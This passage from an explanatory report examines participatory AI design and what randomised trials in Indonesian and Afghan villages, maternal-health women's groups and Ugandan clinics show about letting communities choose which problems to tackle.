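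The editors had good reasons, and they had unusual power because Wikipedia can't exist without their unpaid work. But the summaries were for other people, such as a teenager who gives up on an article about photosynthesis and might have liked a simpler version. The stakeholders who were easiest to hear made the decision, and no group of struggling readers took part in the argument.

In an earlier case from New Zealand, researchers had built a model that used public records to predict which newborns would suffer abuse, and officials proposed to test it on about 60,000 babies born in 2015. They would score the babies, then wait two years to see whether the predictions came true. The minister for social development, Anne Tolley, stopped the study. The news site Stuff published the note she wrote in the margin of the proposal: "Not on my watch! These are children not lab rats".

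Tolley objected that officials would know that a child was in danger and do nothing. A serious counterargument is that without the study nobody would have had the scores, so no child would have lost any help, and acting on untested predictions could lead social workers to investigate innocent families. A test on older records could have avoided part of the problem. As an elected politician, Tolley had the job of making this decision, but the parents who would have been scored had no say in it either. After her refusal, some of the same researchers went on to build a screening tool for child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

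### How much say participants usually get

A review by Delgado and colleagues found that few projects that call themselves participatory let stakeholders shape their purpose. Another review from the same year, by Corbett and colleagues, placed recent projects on Arnstein's ladder and found that most informed or consulted people and few shared control. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) draws on both reviews. According to *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025), researchers in some of the projects that Corbett and colleagues reviewed tried to "fix" participants' opinions.

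These reviews depend on what researchers chose to publish, so they could underestimate how often people choose their own problems. A project run entirely by a community might never appear in an academic journal. The reviews are more reliable evidence of what academics and companies mean by "participatory", which is usually that they asked for comments.

The largest models can cost more than a billion dollars to train, and Elmqvist and colleagues accept that no community process can realistically have much influence at that stage. They focus on systems that people build on top of these models for a particular place or profession. Communities can still decide a lot about these systems, including which problem to work on, but not what the underlying model learned or which languages it handles well.

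Critics call the worst cases of community involvement "participation washing". For example, an employment office that has already bought a risk score could invite jobseekers to choose the colours of the labels, then announce that it had designed the system with them. It could answer later complaints by saying that jobseekers had been involved, which would make the system harder to oppose. Mona Sloane and colleagues, who popularised the criticism, add that much participation is unpaid work, such as labelling data, from which only the developer profits.

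This danger has existed since participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions and researchers worked together on the computers arriving in factories and offices. Elmqvist and colleagues mention that workers resisted change less when they had influence over it. They count this as a success, and it often was. But a manager who has already made up his mind would also like less resistance, and may find it easier to make workers feel they have influence than to give them any.

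Practitioners mostly say that participation should start earlier and last longer. Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* that this is difficult. They held two workshops in which 14 members of the public, including priests, journalists and retirees, imagined AI agents and made models of them from Lego, Play-Doh and scrap paper. At a third workshop, which these participants did not attend, 43 officials, experts and people from industry and non-profits discussed whether some of the ideas could work. Schneiders and colleagues now think that the same participants should stay for the whole process.

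The researchers also admit that their short introduction to AI may have nudged people towards their own views. The task itself was a larger nudge because everyone had to invent an AI agent, so a retiree who wanted a more frequent bus could not have proposed that instead.

Ajmani and colleagues suggest a stricter standard. People should first understand what they are taking part in, then be free to refuse, and finally be able to influence the result. For the last two conditions, an outsider can check whether the participants could have stopped the project and whether anything changed because of them, which is easier than checking for good intentions. Te Hiku and the activists who count feminicides pass easily, but the jobseekers who chose the colours do not. A community can still be wrong about what will help it, so passing this test shows only that its participation was real.

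### Non-profits that build with AI

Many projects started by people close to a problem come from small non-profits. Fast Forward, an American organisation that supports technology non-profits, surveyed 119 of them in 20 countries for its *2026 AI for Humanity Report* (2026). All of them use AI to deliver their main service, not just for office tasks such as writing emails. Fast Forward also interviewed 20 leaders of non-profits and funders.

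Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported the work, and its head co-wrote a companion paper that encourages funders to invest in this kind of project. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in the conclusion that charities need more of it, though that doesn't make the answers false.

The 2025 survey is a better guide to which problems these organisations work on than the 2026 overview, which groups its findings under delivery, investment, capacity and values. Fast Forward's *2025 AI for Humanity Report* (2025) lists education, economic empowerment and health among the main areas. Uchida (2025), in *What data says about nonprofits building AI solutions*, lists chatbots, recommendation systems and tools that organise information as typical products. One respondent, Tarjimly, runs an app that connects volunteer translators with people who need an interpreter. Of the organisations that build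 their service around AI, 30 per cent have budgets below $500,000, which would have made them ineligible for the OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund.

Uchida also reports that 70 per cent of the non-profits building AI use feedback from their communities when they update their products, but by then someone has already chosen the problem. Founders may bring some knowledge of what their community needs to that choice. In Fast Forward's *2025 Impact Report*, 85 per cent of organisations have a founder with personal experience of the problem they work on. A founder who was once a refugee will notice things that an engineer at Google would not, but after ten years, and with staff to pay, they may no longer want quite what new arrivals want.

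The survey can't show how often AI was the right choice, because Fast Forward's *2026 AI for Humanity Report Survey Interest Form* was open only to people from non-profits that already used it. A charity that had considered a chatbot but hired another adviser instead would not have been among the 119 respondents. Bridgespan's broader survey of the sector, *Turning AI Opportunity into Strategy* (2026), found that 70 per cent of non-profit leaders and staff thought their organisations were missing important opportunities to use AI, but only 8 per cent had a plan for the next year or two.

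## What trials show when communities choose

Te Hiku Media and the activists who count feminicides chose their own problems and got tools they could use, but nobody knows what would have happened if a developer had chosen for them. Researchers can answer this kind of question with a randomised trial, in which they assign places by lottery to different ways of choosing problems and compare the results. The lottery makes the places alike on average in other respects. Crowe and colleagues' comparison of patients' priorities with registered trials was not randomised.

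Supporters of community choice often promise three benefits. People may choose different projects from those leaders or experts would choose, the projects may do more good, and people may accept the result more readily because they had a say. Each benefit can occur without the others. For example, jobseekers who vote for a risk score the employment office already wanted may accept it more readily, but their vote has not changed the project or what it does for them.

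The main trials come from village development and public health, and none of them involved AI.

### Votes and meetings in two countries

*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) describes an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages. The villages were part of a national programme, funded by a World Bank loan, in which each village proposed two projects a year, such as a road or a well. Everyone in the village could help choose one project, and only women chose the other. Each hamlet, a cluster of houses within the village, first nominated one project for each choice.

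Thirty-two villages then picked the winners at meetings, as usual. About 48 people attended a typical meeting, most of them officials, neighbourhood heads or representatives of village groups. In the other 17, all adults could vote, and about 800 per village did, or 79 per cent of those eligible.

| Type of project | General, by vote | General, by meeting | Women's, by vote | Women's, by meeting |
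|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road or bridge | 59% | 61% | 47% | 32% |
| Water or sanitation | 12% | 13% | 35% | 26% |
| Irrigation | 24% | 19% | 12% | 29% |
| Other | 6% | 6% | 6% | 13% |

Voting hardly changed which types of general project villages chose. Women who voted chose more roads and water systems and less irrigation than women's meetings did, but with only 17 voting villages, these differences could easily be due to chance.

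Villagers cared more about where a project was built than what type it was, because a road two kilometres away was little use to them. The women's votes did affect location, moving projects to poorer hamlets. Oddly, their votes also seemed to favour the types of project that village leaders preferred, although the evidence for this is weak. Olken suggests that leaders had more influence over the nominations in poorer hamlets. If so, poor women could vote for a project close to home but had little say in which projects were nominated.

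*Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013) reports a larger experiment in 250 Afghan villages, which received an average of about $30,000 each from a national programme. In every village, an elected council with equal numbers of men and women consulted the villagers and listed possible projects. Half of the villages then held a secret ballot, and the projects with the most votes won. In the other half, the council held a public meeting but made the final decision itself.

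Monitors visited about half of the villages. On average, a third of adults attended the meetings, while about 60 per cent voted in the ballots. At the meetings, roughly half of the council members gave an opinion, compared with one in eight of the other men and one in 20 of the other women. Council members alone settled the choice in 35 per cent of meetings.

Before the villages chose, the researchers asked ordinary men, male leaders and influential women (mostly relatives of powerful men) which project they wanted most. Villages typically selected three projects from a list of five. The projects chosen by ballot were similar to those chosen at meetings, and differed mainly in which came first.

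| Whose favourite project came first? | Villages with meetings | Change with a ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Male leaders' | 37% | −14.5 percentage points |
| Influential women's | 25% | −11.3 percentage points |
| Ordinary men's | 33% | −7.2 percentage points (could be chance) |

The ballots therefore weakened the leaders' influence, but there is no sign that they brought the first project closer to what ordinary men had asked for. Electricity was the first project in 38 per cent of the villages with ballots and 19 per cent of those with meetings, although only about 6 per cent of ordinary men had named it their favourite. Some of them had wanted schools or clinics, which seldom made the list because they needed coordination with a ministry. Almost as many women as men voted, and ordinary women may have preferred electricity, but the researchers lacked the money and access to survey them beforehand.

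*Direct democracy and resource allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2017), the published version of the study, adds that ballots also reduced leaders' influence over where projects were located.

The Indonesian study may have found less change in the types of project partly because it was smaller. Beath and colleagues also point out that most Afghan villages are a single settlement, so people there argued more about the type of project than its location. Indonesian villages also expected money again the next year, so leaders could promise the losers a turn later. One Indonesian village head had planned to steer a meeting towards a project for a hamlet whose support he needed in an election. When the lottery gave his village a vote instead, he persuaded another hamlet to vote for that project by promising to lobby for a road in theirs.

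Both experiments compared two ways for a village to choose. Neither included villages where an engineer or a government official chose alone, which would have been closer to developer-led choice. The experiments therefore provide more evidence about how a community should choose than about whether it should choose at all.

### People liked having a vote

The clearest effect in Indonesia was on what people thought of the result. In villages that voted, the share of people who said the project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher, and the share who expected to benefit from it was 18 points higher. People in these villages were also more likely to call it fair. The share who planned to contribute labour was 16 points higher, but the share who planned to give money was no higher.

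People gave these answers before construction began, and the programme went on to fund only 12 of the 49 general projects and 11 of the 49 women's projects. Respondents were judging the decision and what they hoped would come of it. Nobody checked whether they later helped with construction.

Olken offers good evidence that villagers liked the voting itself, more than any change in the projects. Both men and women were more satisfied with the general project, on which both had voted, but only women were more satisfied with the women's project, on which only women had voted. The effect remained after Olken accounted for the type of project, its location and whether it was the respondent's favourite. Secret deals like the village head's could explain some of the satisfaction, but the survey found almost no sign of leaders paying voters or throwing parties for them.

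In Afghanistan the researchers asked about village leaders and the local economy when most projects had started but only about a fifth were finished. Averaged over four questions, answers were about 0.08 standard deviations more favourable in the villages with ballots. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect.) The gain was somewhat larger among women than men.

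People can also be satisfied with a process that left out something they cared about. When monitors interviewed Afghan men who had just taken part, 40 per cent said that some important projects had not been considered, yet almost all were satisfied with the process. Jobseekers could likewise be satisfied with an employment office's vote on its four AI projects even if many of them wanted something that was not on the ballot. The office would miss this if it reported only how satisfied they were.

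Voting also left people better informed about what had been chosen. In Indonesia, it raised the share of people who could correctly name the chosen general project and its location by about 19 percentage points, and the share who could do so for the women's project by 25 points. A jobseeker who knows what the office has agreed to build can at least complain if it builds something else.

Satisfaction rose more in Indonesia's poorer villages. In the richest ones, voting made almost no difference to how fair people thought the project was. Voting may therefore not have the same effect at an employment office in Berlin.

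### Women's groups and newborn deaths

Neither village experiment shows that voting led to projects that did more good. The Indonesian one ended too early to tell, and Beath and colleagues found no systematic evidence that ballots increased the average impact of Afghan projects. Trials of women's groups in poor, mostly rural areas provide better evidence on results because they counted deaths.

A trained local woman leads each group through a cycle of meetings, using stories, games and pictures so that members who cannot read can take part. *Strategies to increase demand for maternal health services in resource-limited settings* gives four phases:

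1. The women identify problems that mothers and babies face locally, and decide which matter most.
2. They plan solutions that they can manage with the money and people they have.
3. They carry out the plan. Groups in Nepal, for example, set up emergency funds and arranged stretchers to carry women to a clinic.
4. They assess what worked and what to do next.

In Nepal, one facilitator ran nine such meetings a month for a population of about 7,000.

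*Women's groups practising participatory learning and action* (Prost and colleagues, 2013) combined seven randomised trials from Bangladesh, India, Malawi and Nepal. Areas with women's groups had about 20 per cent fewer newborn deaths than areas with usual care, according to the summary in *Sustainability of community-based women's groups*. In the trials where at least about a third of pregnant women took part, the reduction was 33 per cent.

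Prost and colleagues corrected their calculations in 2014 because they had averaged the trials' odds ratios directly. An odds ratio of 0.5 means that a programme halved the odds of death, and 2 means that it doubled them. Two trials with these results should average to no effect, but the plain average is 1.25, which suggests harm. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1, which means no effect.

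Not every trial found fewer deaths. Azad and colleagues reported in 2010 that women's groups in three rural districts of Bangladesh had made no clear difference to newborn deaths. There were few groups for the size of the population, so few pregnant women attended. A later trial in the same districts had several times as many groups, and newborn deaths fell by more than a third. A trial in the slums of Mumbai also found no reduction. *Women's Groups to Improve Maternal and Child Health Outcomes* calls the results of the seven trials "promising but mixed".

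The share of women who take part therefore seems important, and the two Bangladeshi trials are better evidence for this than a comparison between countries. But this does not show that choosing the problem saved lives, because when more women attend, more also learn things such as how to dry and wrap a newborn at once and when to seek help, regardless of who chose the topic.

*Exploring the equity impact of a maternal and newborn health intervention* supports this explanation with evidence from interviews and 42 discussions with women at four trial sites. Both poor and better-off women had lacked knowledge, and they learned from the facilitator and one another. But the groups also helped with costs, which a standard lesson might not have done. They helped some women pay for care, and facilitators made sure that plans were cheap enough for poor women to follow.

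The seven trials compared women's groups with usual care, so the 20 per cent figure reflects everything the groups did, not only their choice of priorities. Researchers could test how much that choice matters by comparing women's groups with Care Groups in a randomised trial. In Care Groups, paid facilitators teach volunteers a fixed set of health messages to pass on to their neighbours. Both kinds of group would hold meetings and share much of the same health advice, but only the women's groups would set their own priorities.

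The women also chose within limits, because the organisers had already decided that the groups would work on the health of mothers and babies. A group that thought its worst problem was a landlord would have had to take that up elsewhere.

### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

Björkman and Svensson's *Power to the People* (2009) made an even stronger case for involving communities. The trial covered 50 rural clinics in Uganda and the communities around them. Half of the communities received information about how their clinic was performing, then met its staff to agree on improvements. In those communities, deaths of children under five fell by about a third, people used the clinics more, and staff missed fewer days of work. A follow-up study found that the benefits had lasted four years, according to VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?*.

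In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) tried to repeat this on a larger scale. Their full experiment covered 376 clinics, some of which received only part of the programme. The main comparison was between clinics that received the whole programme and clinics that received none of it. For this comparison, they followed 7,288 households near 187 clinics.

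Communities first got a report card that compared their clinic with the district average. About 100 people typically met to write a plan, while clinic staff wrote their own. About 50 residents and four staff then met to agree on what each side would do, and organisers came back every six months to check on progress. The residents chose which of the clinic's failings to work on, but the researchers had chosen health care as the subject and supplied the information.

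After 20 months, the programme had made no measurable difference to child deaths, children's health or how often people used the clinics. Care was slightly better (by 0.07 standard deviations) and patients were slightly more satisfied (by 0.08). For example, patients were 2.3 percentage points more likely to say that someone had explained their diagnosis clearly. Clinics were also 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important medicines, which is probably the most valuable of these changes.

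Residents did not put more pressure on the staff, although the programme was supposed to work through such pressure. They were even slightly less likely to think the community would find out if a health worker made no effort. Raffler and colleagues conclude that staff improved because the programme affected them directly.

One reason the researchers give for the difference from the 2009 results is that Ugandan children were much healthier by the time of the later trial, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. The later programme did reduce child deaths in the areas where they had been most common at the start. In similar trials in other countries, effects also tended to be larger where health had been worse. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one of many possible ways to group the clinics and from a handful of trials that also differed in other ways.

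Residents also had little power over the staff. They could not sack a nurse or tell whether an empty medicine cupboard was the nurse's fault or the government's. The effect on the quality of care nearly doubled where local health officials, who could discipline staff, came to the meetings. But officials chose whether to attend, and may have gone where clinics were already prepared to improve.

Fewer than one in five households near the clinics had heard of the meetings. Raffler and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because similar programmes usually reach few people directly. Chance may explain some of the difference between the two trials, since the first had only 50 clinics. The first trial's result was good evidence in 2009, but a funder who now expects community meetings to cut child deaths by a third is ignoring the larger trial.

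### How much of this applies to AI

The finding that leaders dominate meetings probably carries over best, because it depends little on what people are choosing. Caseworkers would dominate a meeting with jobseekers, as council members did with villagers in Afghanistan. A secret ballot would help with that, but it would not fix a list of options that left out what jobseekers wanted, as the experience of poorer hamlets in Indonesia suggests.

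Greater acceptance may carry over to AI too, but the villagers were already familiar with roads and wells. Someone who votes for AI case summaries without having seen one may feel misled when they contain mistakes, and may resent the choice more than if the office had made it. The researchers also measured the villagers' satisfaction only within two years of the choice, so it may have faded later.

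The health results are the hardest to apply. A women's group in Nepal could itself do much of what it decided on, such as visiting a pregnant neighbour or saving for an emergency. Jobseekers who decide to tackle late payments depend on the office that runs the claims system. In this respect they are more like the residents around the Ugandan clinics, who could agree on a plan but could not make anyone carry it out.

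A trial with employment offices could test the three benefits separately. Researchers could give 100 offices the same four candidate projects and the same budget, then let developers choose at half the offices and jobseekers and caseworkers choose at the other half. They would know within weeks whether the choices differed. To measure acceptance, they could compare only offices with the same project, much as Olken compared general projects. Those offices might still differ in other ways.

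Results would take longer and need a measure that suits all four projects. Counting days of delay would almost automatically favor the late-payments project, and counting caseworkers' hours would favor the summaries. The researchers could instead count how many jobseekers had fallen behind on rent or found work a year later, but a single AI project might have only a small effect on either.

Deployment is easier to count, but a trial that measured it would have to be large. Two of the 14 projects discussed in Lin and colleagues' interviews were deployed. If that rate were typical and letting stakeholders choose the problem doubled it, researchers would need about 130 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.
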